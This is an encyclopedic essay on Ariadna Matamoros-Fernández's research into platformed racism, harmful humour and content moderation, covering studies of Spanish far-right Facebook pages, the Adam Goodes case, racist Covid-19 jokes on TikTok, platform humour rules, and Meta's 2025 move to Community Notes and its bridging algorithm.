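# Ariadna Matamoros-Fernández's critique of content moderation and automated hate speech detection

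## Covert racism and the idea of platformed racism, 2016–2021

Ariadna Matamoros-Fernández is a media scholar who studies how racism circulates on social media and why platforms' rules and tools miss so much of it. She has a journalism degree from the Autonomous University of Barcelona, a master's in new media from the University of Amsterdam and a 2018 doctorate from the Queensland University of Technology (QUT), according to her QUT profile. She is now an associate professor at University College Dublin. Its Centre for Digital Policy says she has advised bodies including Meta, Google, the British communications regulator Ofcom and Australia's eSafety Commissioner. Meta has also funded some of her research.

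Her subject is content moderation, meaning how a platform sets rules for what users post, finds posts that break them and decides what to do about those posts. Gillespie, Aufderheide and colleagues (2020), in *Expanding the debate about content moderation*, a joint essay by nine scholars including Matamoros-Fernández, also count the human labour, the technology and the appeals process as parts of moderation. Large platforms find most violations through user reports and classifiers, which are programs that assign content to a category, such as hateful or not hateful, usually after learning from examples that people have labelled. Moderation can fail by taking down harmless content (over-removal) or by leaving harmful content up (under-removal). A platform can easily do both at once, as Matamoros-Fernández, Bartolo and Troynar (2023) later argued about jokes in *Humour as an online safety issue*.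 Her earlier work is mostly about under-removal, particularly of racism that stays up because no rule or tool identifies it as racism.

### Extreme-right parties on Facebook in Spain

In *Hate Speech and Covert Discrimination on Social Media*, Ben-David and Matamoros-Fernández (2016) studied how hostility to immigrants spread on Facebook under the platform's hate speech rules. Those rules banned content that "directly attacks people" on grounds such as race, national origin or religion, but at the time the company usually acted only when a user reported something. They collected the activity on the pages of seven Spanish extreme-right groups (six parties and an association) between 2009 and 2013, which yielded about 15,600 posts. For comparison, they added 32,343 posts from the page of the Partido Popular, the conservative party that came to power in 2011.

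The researchers used a program to count the most frequent words on each page and the words that appeared within two positions of them, then grouped the results into clusters such as immigration, Islam, Moroccans and insults. Two coders sorted the ten photos and ten links that drew the most likes, shares and comments on each page each year, 272 images and 306 links in all. The coders agreed almost perfectly on the images (Cohen's kappa of 0.96) but much less on the links (0.66). Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1. The researchers also mapped which other pages each party had "liked".

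Three of the extreme-right pages gave immigration far more room than the Partido Popular did:

| Page | Posts analysed | Immigration words per 100 posts and comments (median) | Anti-immigration share of the most popular images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plataforma per Catalunya | 3,362 | 30 | 75% |
| España 2000 | 1,997 | 8 | 31% |
| Democracia Nacional | 1,794 | 6 | 11% |
| Partido Popular | 32,343 | 1 | 0% |

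The image percentages come from small samples, with at most thirty images for Plataforma per Catalunya (ten a year for three years). The word counts are more reliable. On that party's page, the Spanish word for "dangerous" appeared beside words about Islam 48 times in 2012 and 67 times in 2013.

Ben-David and Matamoros-Fernández found no overt hate speech in the parties' own text updates. The slurs and threats were in the comments underneath, where one user of the España 2000 page wanted people to throw Molotov cocktails at mosques. The parties engaged in what the researchers call covert discrimination, meaning hostility to a group expressed without slurs or threats. They expressed it through pictures, links to anti-immigration blogs, and repeated association of immigrants with crime.

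The study describes this division of labour as a chain of "liability transference". Facebook's terms make users answerable for what they post. A party that runs a page is answerable for its own picture or link but not for the comments below, so it can leave the slurs to its followers. Users were unlikely to report much of either, because the parties' pages sat in a network of foreign far-right pages, far from the mainstream Spanish media, and people who might have objected seldom visited. That last point is an inference. Ben-David and Matamoros-Fernández could not see how Facebook handled reports, and they did not investigate whether the parties held back on purpose to satisfy its rules.

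Some of the material the study calls covert is openly hostile. Two of the images portray Muslims as pigs and as primitives who favour stoning women. They count as covert because a search for hateful words misses them; the researchers write that with text analysis alone, they would have concluded that these parties do not use hate speech. "Covert" here therefore describes the limits of the detection method as much as the content. At the other end of the range, the study counts as stigmatising a post in which Plataforma per Catalunya asked for illegal entry to become a crime. Many people would call that a policy demand, and a rule against it would also cover a lot of ordinary politics. The distinction between overt and covert is useful for describing what word-based moderation misses, but much less so for deciding what to take down, and Ben-David and Matamoros-Fernández do not claim that it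 matches Facebook's rules or the law.

They also hold that the covert posts "trigger" the followers' overt hatred, though the evidence for this is thinner. Hostile comments follow when a party posts a link, but people who follow an anti-immigration party presumably held their opinions already, and the parties were hardening their line anyway during these years of economic crisis. To separate the effect of the posts from the make-up of the audience, someone would have to see how the same followers behaved without the posts.

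Other research supports the narrower claim that blatant racism draws most of the attention. *Kneeling only goes to highlight your ignorance* is a study of 6,850 tweets about footballers who took the knee, an anti-racist gesture, during Euro 2020. Open abuse of Black England players after the team lost the final drew most of the public condemnation. The study examines the subtler racism in the surrounding discussion, where people dismissed the subject by insisting that England is not a racist country.

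Spain's government has since taken on some of the reporting itself. Its Observatory on Racism and Xenophobia identified 31,003 hateful or discriminatory items on social media in May 2026, and platforms removed 65% of the items notified to them, according to Digital Watch's *Spain reports higher removal of online hate speech content* (2026). Reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations whose notices platforms prioritise, worked better than reports from ordinary users. This is a real change from 2013, but the removal rate covers only items that somebody has noticed and judged to qualify, which tends to exclude covert material.

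### Adam Goodes and the two meanings of the term

The Spanish study had treated Facebook's buttons and rules, along with what people wrote, as part of the explanation for racism on the site. A year later, Matamoros-Fernández named this idea "platformed racism" and applied it to a widely debated Australian case.

Adam Goodes was an Aboriginal star of the Australian Football League (AFL). In 2013 a spectator aimed a racial slur at him during a match. Two years later he celebrated a goal with an Indigenous war dance in front of the rival Carlton supporters. He said he had hoped they would take it as a challenge and answer "bring it on". Instead, according to the National Museum of Australia, crowds booed him with renewed intensity at every match. The booing continued even though clubs tried to discourage it and many fans and public figures defended him. He retired at the end of the season, and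 the AFL later apologised.

In *Platformed racism*, Matamoros-Fernández (2017) followed the controversy over the booing across Twitter, Facebook and YouTube. She used issue mapping, a method that traces the people, themes and objects in a dispute from one platform to the next. By "platformed racism" she means racism that arises from a platform's design, business model and policies together with the habits of its users. The term has two meanings. The first is that platforms both amplify and manufacture racist discourse. The second is that the ways platforms set and enforce rules can reproduce social inequalities, though they can also address them.

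In the Goodes case she found that users disguised racist abuse, often as humour, and worked to spread it, while the platforms' features and algorithms helped both overt and covert racism circulate. The 2016 paper had already outlined how a recommendation system might do this. EdgeRank, Facebook's ranking algorithm at the time, tracked what people liked and clicked and offered them more of the same, so a person who liked one racist page could expect to see others. This can happen without anyone at the company favouring racism, if the system treats a liking for racist jokes like any other taste.

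Reporting was also part of the problem. Editorial control on a platform is spread across its technical infrastructure, its written policies, its paid moderators and the users who share, hide and flag content. Matamoros-Fernández argues that this obscured the amount and type of abuse. A report button takes one item at a time, so when a campaign against one man is spread across memes, comments and videos on three sites, moderators receive it as unrelated complaints.

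The Online Hate Prevention Institute, an Australian organisation, published a briefing at the time, *Report “Adam Goodes for the Flog of the Year” Page* ("flog" is an Australian insult), to rally its supporters against Facebook pages that had become, in its words, "hotbeds for blatantly racist comments and memes". The briefing collected examples, rebutted the usual justifications for the booing, and explained how to report the material to Facebook and Twitter. It also stressed from the start that racism did not inspire all of the booing. That concession matters for the theory because a page that calls a footballer a flog breaks no rule against racism and may have nothing to do with race. Whether race is involved depends on the slur of 2013, the war dance, and who else is posting on the page. A moderator who sees only the reported item lacks this context and could leave the page up in good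 faith.

### Reactions, memes and private chat

After the Goodes study, Matamoros-Fernández turned to material with even less text. Her article on Belgium, published in First Monday's issue on emoji, *Volume 23, Number 9* (2018), examines emoji and Facebook's reaction buttons in racist discourse. The buttons let a user answer a post with, for instance, an angry or laughing face. The article follows up a point from her work on Spain with Ben-David, that Facebook's hate speech policy covered content but not the likes and shares that spread it. An angry face under a news story about Muslims can express hostility to Muslims or to the story, and it looks the same either way. The Social Media Lab's *I 👍Your Hate* later reported something similar on the messaging app Telegram, where cheerful reactions such as the thumbs-up, largely harmless on their own, piled up under xenophobic posts about Venezuelan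 migrants and under a call to kill and torture sex offenders.

Her 2020 article *'El Negro de WhatsApp' meme, digital blackface, and racism on social media* examines a joke that was popular in Spain. Senders hid a photograph of a naked Black man behind an innocuous picture so that the recipient would open it unawares. Matamoros-Fernández places the meme in a long tradition, in American popular culture and beyond, of turning Black bodies into goods for the amusement of others. The online form of this tradition is known as digital blackface, in which people who aren't Black use images or personas of Black people for amusement or self-expression. On this reading, the harm doesn't depend on what the sender feels. Most senders probably thought they were playing a rude prank on a friend, which requires no ill will towards anyone. But the prank only works if its audience finds a Black man's body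 funny or shocking, a response that Matamoros-Fernández traces to the older history.

She also argues that encrypted apps strengthen the "backstage" of racism, a term the sociologists Leslie Picca and Joe Feagin used in 2007 for what white people say about race among themselves, as opposed to in mixed company. A family chat group is one such backstage. It has the same weakness as the Spanish party pages, since the people who would complain aren't present. Racist jokes among friends are far older than phones, but the app lets people pass an exact copy to the next group in a second. One meme, however popular, isn't enough evidence to judge how much difference this makes.

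WhatsApp messages are encrypted so that only the sender and recipients can read them, which prevents the company from running a classifier over them on its servers. In her part of the joint essay on content moderation, Matamoros-Fernández shows that WhatsApp still moderates. It used machine learning to detect abusive behaviour, disabled over two million accounts a month, and scanned what it could still see, such as profile pictures. After accusations that rumours on the app had fed disinformation and mob violence, the company in 2018 cut the number of times a user could forward a message from twenty to five and began to label forwarded messages. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it restricted the forwarding of messages that had already spread widely to one chat at a time.

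WhatsApp credited some of these measures with a 25% fall in forwarding worldwide. Matamoros-Fernández points out that outsiders could not check this figure, because only the company can see group sizes and viral messages. A forwarding limit also slows racist and harmless messages equally. This spares the company from judging context, which she thinks platforms do badly, but it means that a drop in forwarding is not evidence of a drop in racism. Most groups on the app have fewer than ten members, and a limit of five chats does little to stop someone from sharing a joke.

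The alternatives also have drawbacks. Governments have pressed for "backdoor" access to encrypted messages, and a 2018 Australian law requires companies to help police and intelligence agencies get at criminal suspects' conversations. Matamoros-Fernández objects that breaking encryption would expose activists who rely on the app to escape censorship and surveillance. She mentions a proposal to run automated moderation on the user's own device, which might leave the encryption intact. The software would still have to distinguish racist jokes from other jokes, which was also the difficulty with the Goodes pages.

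### What the concept explains

In *Racism, Hate Speech, and Social Media* (2021), Matamoros-Fernández and Farkas reviewed 104 articles from their own field. They examined which countries, platforms and methods researchers had chosen, and how far the work drew on critical race perspectives, which look for racism in institutions and everyday practice as well as in personal prejudice. They concluded that the research covered too narrow a range of countries and platforms and engaged little with critical race perspectives, and that researchers rarely reflected on their own relation to what they studied. Matamoros-Fernández's cases from Spain, Belgium and WhatsApp look like an attempt to fill some of these gaps. *Online networks of racial hate* (2018), a review of ten years of work on cyber-racism, found that most studies relied on qualitative analysis of online text, and called for a wider array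 of methods and more attention to the people targeted. The two reviews are compatible, but the 2018 review's criticism applies more to the idea of platformed racism, which grew out of case studies.

The term "platformed racism" implies that changing a platform's design or rules would change how much racism there is and what form it takes, even with the same users. It also implies that a company can end up protecting some groups worse than others even if none of its employees are racist. "Racism on platforms", by contrast, suggests that racist people bring their views to a neutral venue, in which case the remedy is to remove the posts and ban the people.

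There is decent evidence for the second implication. *Platform Racism*, a US Social Science Research Council essay on the aftermath of the storming of the Capitol, describes the shared database of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body that Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017. Members store a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each terrorist image or video and can then block copies automatically. The forum used the United Nations Security Council's sanctions list to decide what counted as terrorist, and that list had no right-wing extremists on it. The database therefore filled with jihadist material, while far-right material mostly entered only after an attack, as when a gunman murdered 51 Muslims in Christchurch in 2019. The Christchurch videos made up 0.6% of the hashes in the 2019 transparency report. The reason for choosing the list was innocent,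 since companies in different countries needed a definition they could agree on. The phrase "racism on platforms" doesn't cover a case like this, in which the unequal result came from the forum's rules rather than from anything a user posted.

That essay proposes two terms where Matamoros-Fernández had used one. It keeps "platformed racism" for the amplification and circulation of racist discourse, and uses "platform racism" for policies that reinforce racist structures. The split seems useful because the two claims need different evidence. Anyone can check a claim about governance by reading the rules and looking at whom they cover, but a claim about amplification needs data on what people saw and what they would have seen under another design. The single term is also too broad. It covers both governance that reproduces inequality and governance that addresses it, so it is hard to think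 of a moderation policy that would count against the concept.

Other researchers have taken up the term. Hylton, Kilvington and colleagues (2024) applied it to English professional football in *Dear Prime Minister, Mr Musk and Mr Zuckerberg!*. The most interesting use here is *Realism in FIFA?*, because it explains racism through a design choice. The FIFA video games are marketed as realistic and let players influence the cards that represent real footballers. Based on a census of six years of cards, the paper concludes that the drive for realism was itself the catalyst, since racism came in as players tried to keep the cards true to life. A claim of "manufacture" needs this kind of mechanism. However, theευidence comes from one game, and a comparison with a similar game that puts less emphasis on realism would make the case much stronger.

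The Goodes affair is weak evidence that platforms manufacture racism, because both the slur and the booing came from spectators in a stadium. Johns and McCosker compare the broadcast media's reaction to that slur with two episodes that played out mainly on social media: phone recordings of racist rants on public transport, and the arguments around a Maori flash-mob haka in New Zealand. They think the attention to racism on YouTube overshadows the site's capacity to produce "agonistic publics", in which people fight over racism in the open and sometimes find solidarity. If they are right, people also use the comments to challenge abuse, and a study that follows only the abuse will overstate how much the platform contributes to racism.

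Her case studies can show that platforms carry racism and, in some detail, how a joke, a button or a reporting system contributes to it, but not how much racism there would have been without the platform or with a different one. To estimate that, researchers need data on what users did before and after a change in design. WhatsApp's forwarding limit was such a change, introduced worldwide on a known date, but the company did not release the data.

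## Harmful humour and the case for contextual rules, 2022–2023

Many of the people who mocked Adam Goodes or forwarded the WhatsApp meme could say they were only joking. In 2022 and 2023 Matamoros-Fernández made this defence her main subject. She and her co-authors first examined racist jokes on TikTok during the Covid-19 pandemic, then proposed a way for platforms to tell harmful jokes from harmless ones.

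### Covid-19 jokes on TikTok

For *Humor That Harms?*, Matamoros-Fernández, Rodriguez and Wikström (2022) collected 6,544 TikTok videos tagged #coronavirus between January and June 2020. Because TikTok tailors its feed to each user, they wrote a program that browsed the site without logging in and collected videos that people in Australia were likely to see. They kept the 1,286 videos that also carried a tag such as #asian, #china, #wuhan, #funny or #australia, then dropped 305 that were not in English, 90 that users had since made private and 252 that had become unavailable. They coded the remaining 639 and found racist stereotyping in 93, or about one in seven.

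This is not an estimate of how common racism was on TikTok, because the researchers chose some of the tags for being likely to turn it up. The article also reports no measure of agreement between coders, which matters because much of the coding depended on how they heard accents. It does not explain why 252 videos had disappeared. If TikTok removed some of them, it was doing more about racism than the remaining videos suggest.

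Many of the 93 videos drew on the "yellow peril", an old trope that presents Asian people as a threat to the West. In some sketches people panicked at a cough from the kitchen of a Chinese restaurant, or on a train passing through Strathfield, a Sydney suburb with a large Chinese population. In others they received a parcel from China and burned it in the sink or threw it off a balcony. Other videos blamed the pandemic on Chinese people eating bats. The most popular video described in the article, with 425,000 likes, shows a young man dancing to a list of names for the virus that includes "Kung flu".

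The rest were parodies, many of which relied on sound. TikTok's "Use This Sound" button lets users add the audio from someone else's video to their own. One Asian creator made videos in an exaggerated accent, and non-Asian users, often white teenagers and children, lip-synced to his voice. In another popular clip, a man repeats "it's corona time" in a Spanish accent. Some users added it to footage of Asian people they had secretly filmed at an airport, a doctor's office and a university.

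Those last videos have identifiable victims. At the other end of the range, a white creator lip-syncs to a Black woman saying "Can I live?" above a caption about how badly 2020 had begun. The researchers treat this as an audio form of digital blackface, and argue that the borrowed voice becomes the target of the joke even if the creator did not intend it. A viewer could also take the voice as a good expression of exasperation. The article does not break down the 93 videos by type or severity, so readers can't tell how many were like the airport footage and how many were like this one.

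Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues believe that most of these users did not realise they were doing harm, and they withheld links to the videos to protect the users. They write that such videos, together with older racism, created "a breeding ground for physical attacks", then say in the next sentence that they are not claiming a direct causal link between the stereotypes and violence. The first statement is still a causal claim, though a looser one, and the study has no data on attacks. The study does show that racist jokes about the pandemic were easy to find and copy, and that some were very popular.

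### What the platforms' rules said about jokes

*Humour as an online safety issue* (2023), which Matamoros-Fernández wrote with Bartolo and Troynar, begins by explaining why moderators find humour difficult. In ordinary conversation, people try to avoid being ambiguous or saying what they believe to be false, but jokers deliberately do both. Satire, parody, irony and sarcasm overlap, and someone satirising a racist may repeat everything the racist would say. Social media users also copy jokes beyond the audience that knew how to take them, which makes intent even harder to judge.

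The researchers searched the public rules of four platforms on 18 August 2022 for seventeen terms such as "joke", "irony", "mock" and "parody". The main results were:

| Platform | Rules that restrict joking or mockery | Exceptions for humour |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | No mocking of victims of hate crimes or sexual exploitation, among others | Satire, if the user is mocking or criticising the offending element |
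| Twitter | Election rules apply to jokes too | Parody accounts; satire that doesn't mislead people about manipulated media |
| YouTube | No rule specifically about mockery | Insults in scripted satire or stand-up; satire of misinformation |
| TikTok | No degrading statements meant to mock an individual | Satirical content in general; parody accounts |

All four companies gave satire and parody special protection, and none of them properly defined either. Facebook's rules were the most thorough. By then they also banned mocking people for having Covid-19, or claiming that they spread it, on the basis of a protected characteristic such as ethnicity. Several of the TikTok sketches would have broken that rule. TikTok's rule protected "an individual", which offered little protection when a joke targeted everyone in Strathfield.

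Facebook funded the research behind this paper through a competitive grant that Matamoros-Fernández and Amy Johnson won from its content governance scheme for 2020–2021. QUT's *Using positionality to assess humor and power on social media* records the grant, and the paper discloses it. The paper's favourable verdict on Facebook's rules looks fair when checked against the wording its appendix prints for all four companies, though the funding is a reason for some suspicion. The verdict applies only to the published rules. Bartolo (2021), in *'Eyes wide open to the context of content'*, points out that moderators follow much more complex guidelines, which the companies keep private.

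Even a good rule fails if moderators read it too literally. Young, in *Dogwhistles, Discrimination, Humour and the Law*, finds that courts and moderators sometimes struggle to identify discrimination in satire and irony. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, considered one such case. A Croatian page had posted a reworked video of Disney's *The Pied Piper* in which the rats driven from the city of Knin stood for ethnic Serbs. Users complained 397 times, but about forty Croatian-speaking moderators found no violation because they thought the rule required an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. The Board said that an implicit one was enough. The moderators knew the language and presumably the history, so the problem was probably the wording of the rule rather than a lack of local knowledge. This supports the paper's request for clearer rules.

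### Harm without an offended listener

The paper takes the phrase "legal but harmful" from the British debate about online safety, where it meant lawful content that may cause harm. Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues apply it to humour that targets historically marginalised people "in a way that undermines their assurance as to equal status". Roughly, the joke makes it harder for members of the group to count on being treated as equals. This applies whatever the person making or sharing the joke intended, and whether or not anyone in the group feels upset. The researchers prefer "historically marginalised" to "protected" groups because some groups face discrimination that their country's law does not yet recognise. They avoid "hate speech" because people associate the term with illegal speech.

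This idea of harm is much wider than the liberal tradition's. John Stuart Mill held that society may restrict a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others, and thought speech caused such harm in very few cases, mainly incitement to violence and defamation. Joel Feinberg, writing in the 1980s about the limits of the criminal law, defined harm as wrongfully setting back a person's interests. He dealt with some racist jokes under a separate "offence principle", which requires legislators to weigh how serious an offence is, including its extent and duration, against considerations such as the social value of the speech.

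The researchers think that "offence" is the wrong category for these jokes. Offence is a feeling, so anyone can dismiss a complaint by calling the listener too sensitive. They follow the legal scholar Jeremy Waldron, who argues that abuse gradually wears down a group's social standing, and the philosopher Melina Constantine Bell, who argues that such speech counts as harm given modern evidence on psychological harm and bias. Bell keeps the liberal framework but widens what it counts as harm. So the disagreement with Mill and Feinberg is partly about the factual question of whether many small jokes do this much damage.

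They also want platforms to consider harm to society, which they compare to pollution. Pollution builds up over time and affects many people, and environmental law does not require each injury to be traced to one discharge. The analogy is a good argument for making platforms monitor the total amount of demeaning humour, but it gives much less guidance on a single post. A regulator can measure the chemicals in a river and work back to a limit for each factory, but nobody has a comparable measure for jokes. The psychological evidence is also limited. The two studies the paper cites as evidence that jokes raise tolerance for discrimination and violence are about sexist humour, and one reports a "prejudice-releasing" effect, which suggests that the prejudice was already there.

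OpenGlobalRights' *Humor and human rights* objects to critical theory approaches in general. It argues that they find oppression everywhere and let feelings of offence become demands to restrict speech. The complaint about feelings doesn't apply here, since the paper's definition doesn't depend on them. But a rule that requires someone to be hurt at least exempts jokes that nobody minds. Without that requirement, a moderator could act against a joke that most of the group enjoys and claim to be protecting them.

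### Who is joking about whom

The paper borrows two concepts from the feminist philosopher Linda Alcoff to distinguish mockery of the powerful from mockery of the marginalised. Positionality is a person's place in relations of power, such as race, gender and class, which affects what their words mean and do. Discursive context is the other texts and practices an utterance is connected to, including the history of a stereotype. Comedians use a simpler version of positionality when they distinguish "punching up" from "punching down".

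In practice, a moderator would ask who is making the joke and about whom, and then what earlier jokes and images it repeats. In the TikTok article's hypothetical example, a white man who performs the "angry Black woman" stereotype does so from a position of privilege, whereas a Black woman who performs it may be responding to racism and is unlikely to do harm. A rule based only on the performance would treat both cases the same way.

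Bartolo had criticised such even-handed rules two years earlier. In 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests, someone flew a banner reading "White lives matter Burnley" over a football ground. The Cambridge academic Priyamvada Gopal tweeted, "White lives don't matter. As white lives", and Twitter deleted it. Gopal described the tweet as an attack on white supremacy. Under what Bartolo calls formal equality, an attack on white people breaks the rules in the same way as an attack on Black people. Bartolo favours substantive equality, which would have the platform take existing inequality between the groups into account.

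Blackface videos are an easier case for the theory. The YouTube stars Shane Dawson and Jenna Marbles apologised in 2020 for old blackface sketches. The performers were white, the videos were public, and the practice has a long history of demeaning Black people. Facebook banned blackface that year, but YouTube had no specific rule against it.

The paper's hardest case is a cartoon that the Australian cartoonist Mark Knight drew for the *Herald Sun*, showing Serena Williams's outburst at the umpire in the 2018 US Open final, which she lost to Naomi Osaka. Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues accept that the cartoon punches up, because it criticises a famous athlete's poor behaviour. They say it also punches down, because it resembles racist caricatures from the era of segregation in the United States and uses the "angry Black woman" stereotype. In their view, the cartoon is harder to defend as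 mere criticism of a star because Knight is a white man. They conclude that it is legal but harmful humour that platforms could address.

The discursive context mostly decides the case. Williams's fame and Knight's race and sex support different conclusions, and the paper has no method for weighing them together. Under its rule for ambiguous jokes, a platform should carefully assess a joke for harm if one possible reading repeats a long-running racist or sexist trope. This seems a reasonable basis for looking closer, but the rule doesn't cover what to do next. In the paper's favour, Knight could presumably have drawn a criticism of the same tantrum without the old caricature. But a Black artist could have drawn an identical picture, and people who saw an unsigned copy would have seen the same stereotype. Since people who share the cartoon also count as speakers, a platform might also have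 to treat it differently when it is posted to laugh at Williams than when it is posted to condemn Knight.

The European Court of Human Rights faced a similar mixture in *Telo de Abreu v. Portugal*. A male opposition councillor had posted cartoons on his blog depicting a female politician as a pig with bare breasts and stockings, and a Portuguese court fined him for aggravated defamation. The European court called the stereotyping regrettable but held that the fine violated his freedom of expression. The ruling shows that judges can recognise the sexism in a joke and still protect it as political satire. It doesn't follow that a platform should leave such a cartoon up, because criminal punishment is far harsher than anything a platform can do.

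People will also disagree about who has power over whom. A Burnley supporter on a low income might not see a Cambridge academic as the weaker party. The paper answers that everyone occupies several positions at once, such as a white, middle-class queer woman who is privileged by race and class but has less power than white cisgender (non-transgender) men. This is a sensible description, but a moderator must still decide which position counts most in a given joke.

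There is also a privacy problem, which the paper does not address. It argues that platforms can verify harm when they have the relevant information, including the speaker's race, gender and sometimes sexuality. A platform would have to ask users for this information, infer it from their behaviour or let moderators guess from a photograph, though many meme accounts show no face. The TikTok researchers judged users to be "mostly white" from videos. That may be acceptable in a study of 93 clips, but a company doing it routinely would be building records that could endanger some users, such as a gay person in a country that punishes homosexuality. Platforms could avoid most of this by relying on discursive context and on what users say openly about themselves, but they would then misjudge some people who joke about their own group.

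### Remedies and regulation

The proposals are fairly modest. Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues want platforms to define satire, parody and other kinds of humour more fully, and to explain how power affects the harm a joke can do. They want regulators and platforms to consult the people most affected by online abuse, partly because Alcoff warns that privileged people who speak for others can reinforce their oppression. Consultation is also their best protection against policing jokes that a group doesn't mind, although members of a group often disagree. They also want platforms to audit their automated systems to find out whether these remove too much of what marginalised users post or fail to protect them.

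They also want platforms to use measures besides removal and bans. A platform can label a joke, show it to fewer people, switch off sharing or publish educational material about humour and harm. Measures short of removal are known as soft moderation, and also include the volunteer-written Community Notes on X. The researchers are less keen on tools that let users hide content from themselves, because these put the work on the people under attack and do nothing about a joke's effect on everyone else who sees it.

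The British Online Safety Bill at first looked like a way to achieve some of this. Earlier versions required the largest platforms to assess the risks of legal content that could harm adults and explain in their terms of service how they would handle it. Groups such as Open Rights Group and Big Brother Watch warned that this would curtail free speech, especially political dissent, and burden small companies. Another coalition replied that, if done properly, it would let more people from minorities speak. In November 2022 the government replaced these duties for adults with more user controls, a type of remedy the researchers consider inadequate for harm to society. The bill became the Online Safety Act in October 2023 without the duties.

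The European Union's Digital Services Act instead requires platforms that reach about a tenth of the EU's population to assess and reduce systemic risks, including negative effects on fundamental rights such as human dignity, non-discrimination and freedom of expression, and to undergo independent audits. An article in the *Journal of Media Law*, whose abstract appears on Inner Temple Library (2024), finds that British law treats harm narrowly, as physical or psychological injury to individuals from specific illegal activities, while the EU also recognises harm to society and looks for causes in systems.

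The EU's law therefore suits the paper's argument much better, but it does not mention jokes. The researchers found that its examples of lawful harms concerned health, security, elections and disinformation. They argue that it should also cover a steady supply of demeaning humour, as a threat to equality. They also point out that policymakers have been much more willing to recognise harm to society when disinformation threatens the political system than when the people at risk have little political power. Their complaint about this inconsistency is fair, but a platform could still write a respectable assessment of discrimination without discussing humour.

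The researchers say that fears of state overreach are legitimate and that governments can do harm themselves. They reply that the EU's approach could "at least in theory" ease these fears, because the regulator checks how a platform assesses risk and doesn't prescribe which jokes to remove. This helps, but a company that must show auditors that risk is falling has a reason to suppress borderline jokes along with harmful ones. Soft moderation makes such suppression harder to detect, since users may never learn that a platform has shown their post to fewer people. The researchers acknowledge this and call for new ways to hold platforms accountable.

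Vagueness is a harder problem. The paper criticises platforms for leaving satire undefined, but two moderators would not reliably apply the test of "assurance as to equal status" in the same way. In *Online Harm* (2023), an essay for Yale Law School's Information Society Project, Bartolo and Matamoros-Fernández ask whether legal ideas of harm are always the right ones for debating what happens online. Some vagueness is tolerable in a definition that only has to start a discussion inside a company, but users need to be able to predict how a definition will be applied if it decides whether their posts stay up.

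### Judging jokes one at a time

Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues concede that there is no "one-size-fits-all method" for judging humour, and that moderators could most likely apply positionality and discursive context only case by case. This is a large concession because staff could not research the speaker and history behind every piece of content they review. Bartolo had reported that Facebook removed over 22 million pieces of hateful content in a single three-month period, a figure that excludes content the company examined and left up.

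Courts have more time to consider context, and Matamoros-Fernández later helped write a guide for them, *What's in a Joke?* (Godioli, Jacques and colleagues, 2025), on how judges should assess humour in free speech cases. Its ten kinds of context include power relations and the interplay of race, gender and disability, as well as genre, how widely the joke spread and the speaker's reputation. Unlike in the 2023 paper, the reasoning starts from freedom of expression, and any restriction must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim and be necessary and proportionate. For jokes that are reprehensible but fall short of incitement, Godioli and colleagues prefer responses such as content moderation, counterspeech and raising awareness to legal restrictions.

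A ruling by the European Court of Human Rights shows how context can reveal the intent behind a joke. Jean-Marie Le Pen, the French far-right politician, had said that Roma people *volent* naturally, using a verb that means both "fly" and "steal". He claimed it was a harmless pun. The French courts convicted him of insulting an ethnic group, and the European court rejected his complaint, finding that he had meant to stigmatise the Roma. The judges knew who the speaker was and had his full speech and his explanation, whereas a moderator looking at an anonymous TikTok video usually has none of this information.

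The draft of the guide was also meant for platforms' trust and safety staff, according to Columbia University, which hosted a discussion of it in October 2024. The final version is mainly for judges and other legal professionals. Platforms could still use this kind of analysis for appeals, or for a joke so widespread that one decision affects thousands of copies. A TikTok sound is a good candidate because the company can examine it once and see every video that uses it. But a single decision on "It's Corona Time" would apply both to people who danced to it alone in their bedrooms and to people who played it over footage of strangers at an airport.

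## Community Notes and reduced moderation, 2025–2026

Matamoros-Fernández and her co-authors had recommended labels and other added context among the milder measures for harmful jokes. In 2025 Meta adopted a system of added context for its American users, but it left the writing to volunteers and loosened its hate speech rules at the same time.

### What Meta changed in January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta rewrote the hate speech rules for Facebook, Instagram and Threads and announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, reports that Meta renamed the section "hateful conduct", deleted a statement that hate speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion", and cut every mention that it might lead to offline violence. Schneider also lists new permissions, including one for "allegations of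 mental illness or abnormality when based on gender or sexual orientation". CNN (2025) reported that such comments were subject to removal under the old policy. The deleted statement was close to Matamoros-Fernández's idea of harm as damage to a group's standing.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had "destroyed more trust than they've created". The American free speech group FIRE, which quotes this remark, supported the change, arguing that a community with diverse views would be less prone to bias than a small number of fact-checkers. Meta also promised to make fewer enforcement mistakes, cut back on automated flagging and put more people to work on appeals. The digital rights group EFF welcomed these promises in theory but condemned the new permissions. This mixed response seems right and fits Matamoros-Fernández's earlier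 call for audits of automated moderation.

Under the old programme, partner organisations rated claims, and Meta could show posts rated false to fewer people. A note does not reduce a post's reach in this way, according to the Oversight Board's *Community Notes*, a 2026 opinion that Meta requested on where to expand the system. Meta kept working with fact-checkers outside the United States, and it still removes misinformation likely to contribute to imminent physical harm.

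### How the algorithm chooses a note

Meta built its system on the open-source code of X's Community Notes, which Twitter launched as Birdwatch in 2021. Volunteers write notes on posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. Because a simple vote would let the larger camp decide, the system uses a bridging algorithm, a scoring method that favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the original version, which predicts every rating with one formula:

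predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The overall mean reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and the rater intercept reflects one person's leniency. The two factors are positions on a single scale of opinion, which the program learns only from past ratings. When a rater and a note are on the same side of the scale, the product of their factors is positive, which raises the predicted rating. The note intercept is the helpfulness that viewpoint and leniency don't explain, and it serves as the note's score.

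The program chooses values that keep prediction errors small, with a penalty on large values. The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, so the program attributes ratings to viewpoint wherever possible before raising a note's intercept. A note appears publicly if its intercept is at least 0.40, counts as unhelpful at −0.08 or below, and needs more ratings if it falls in between.

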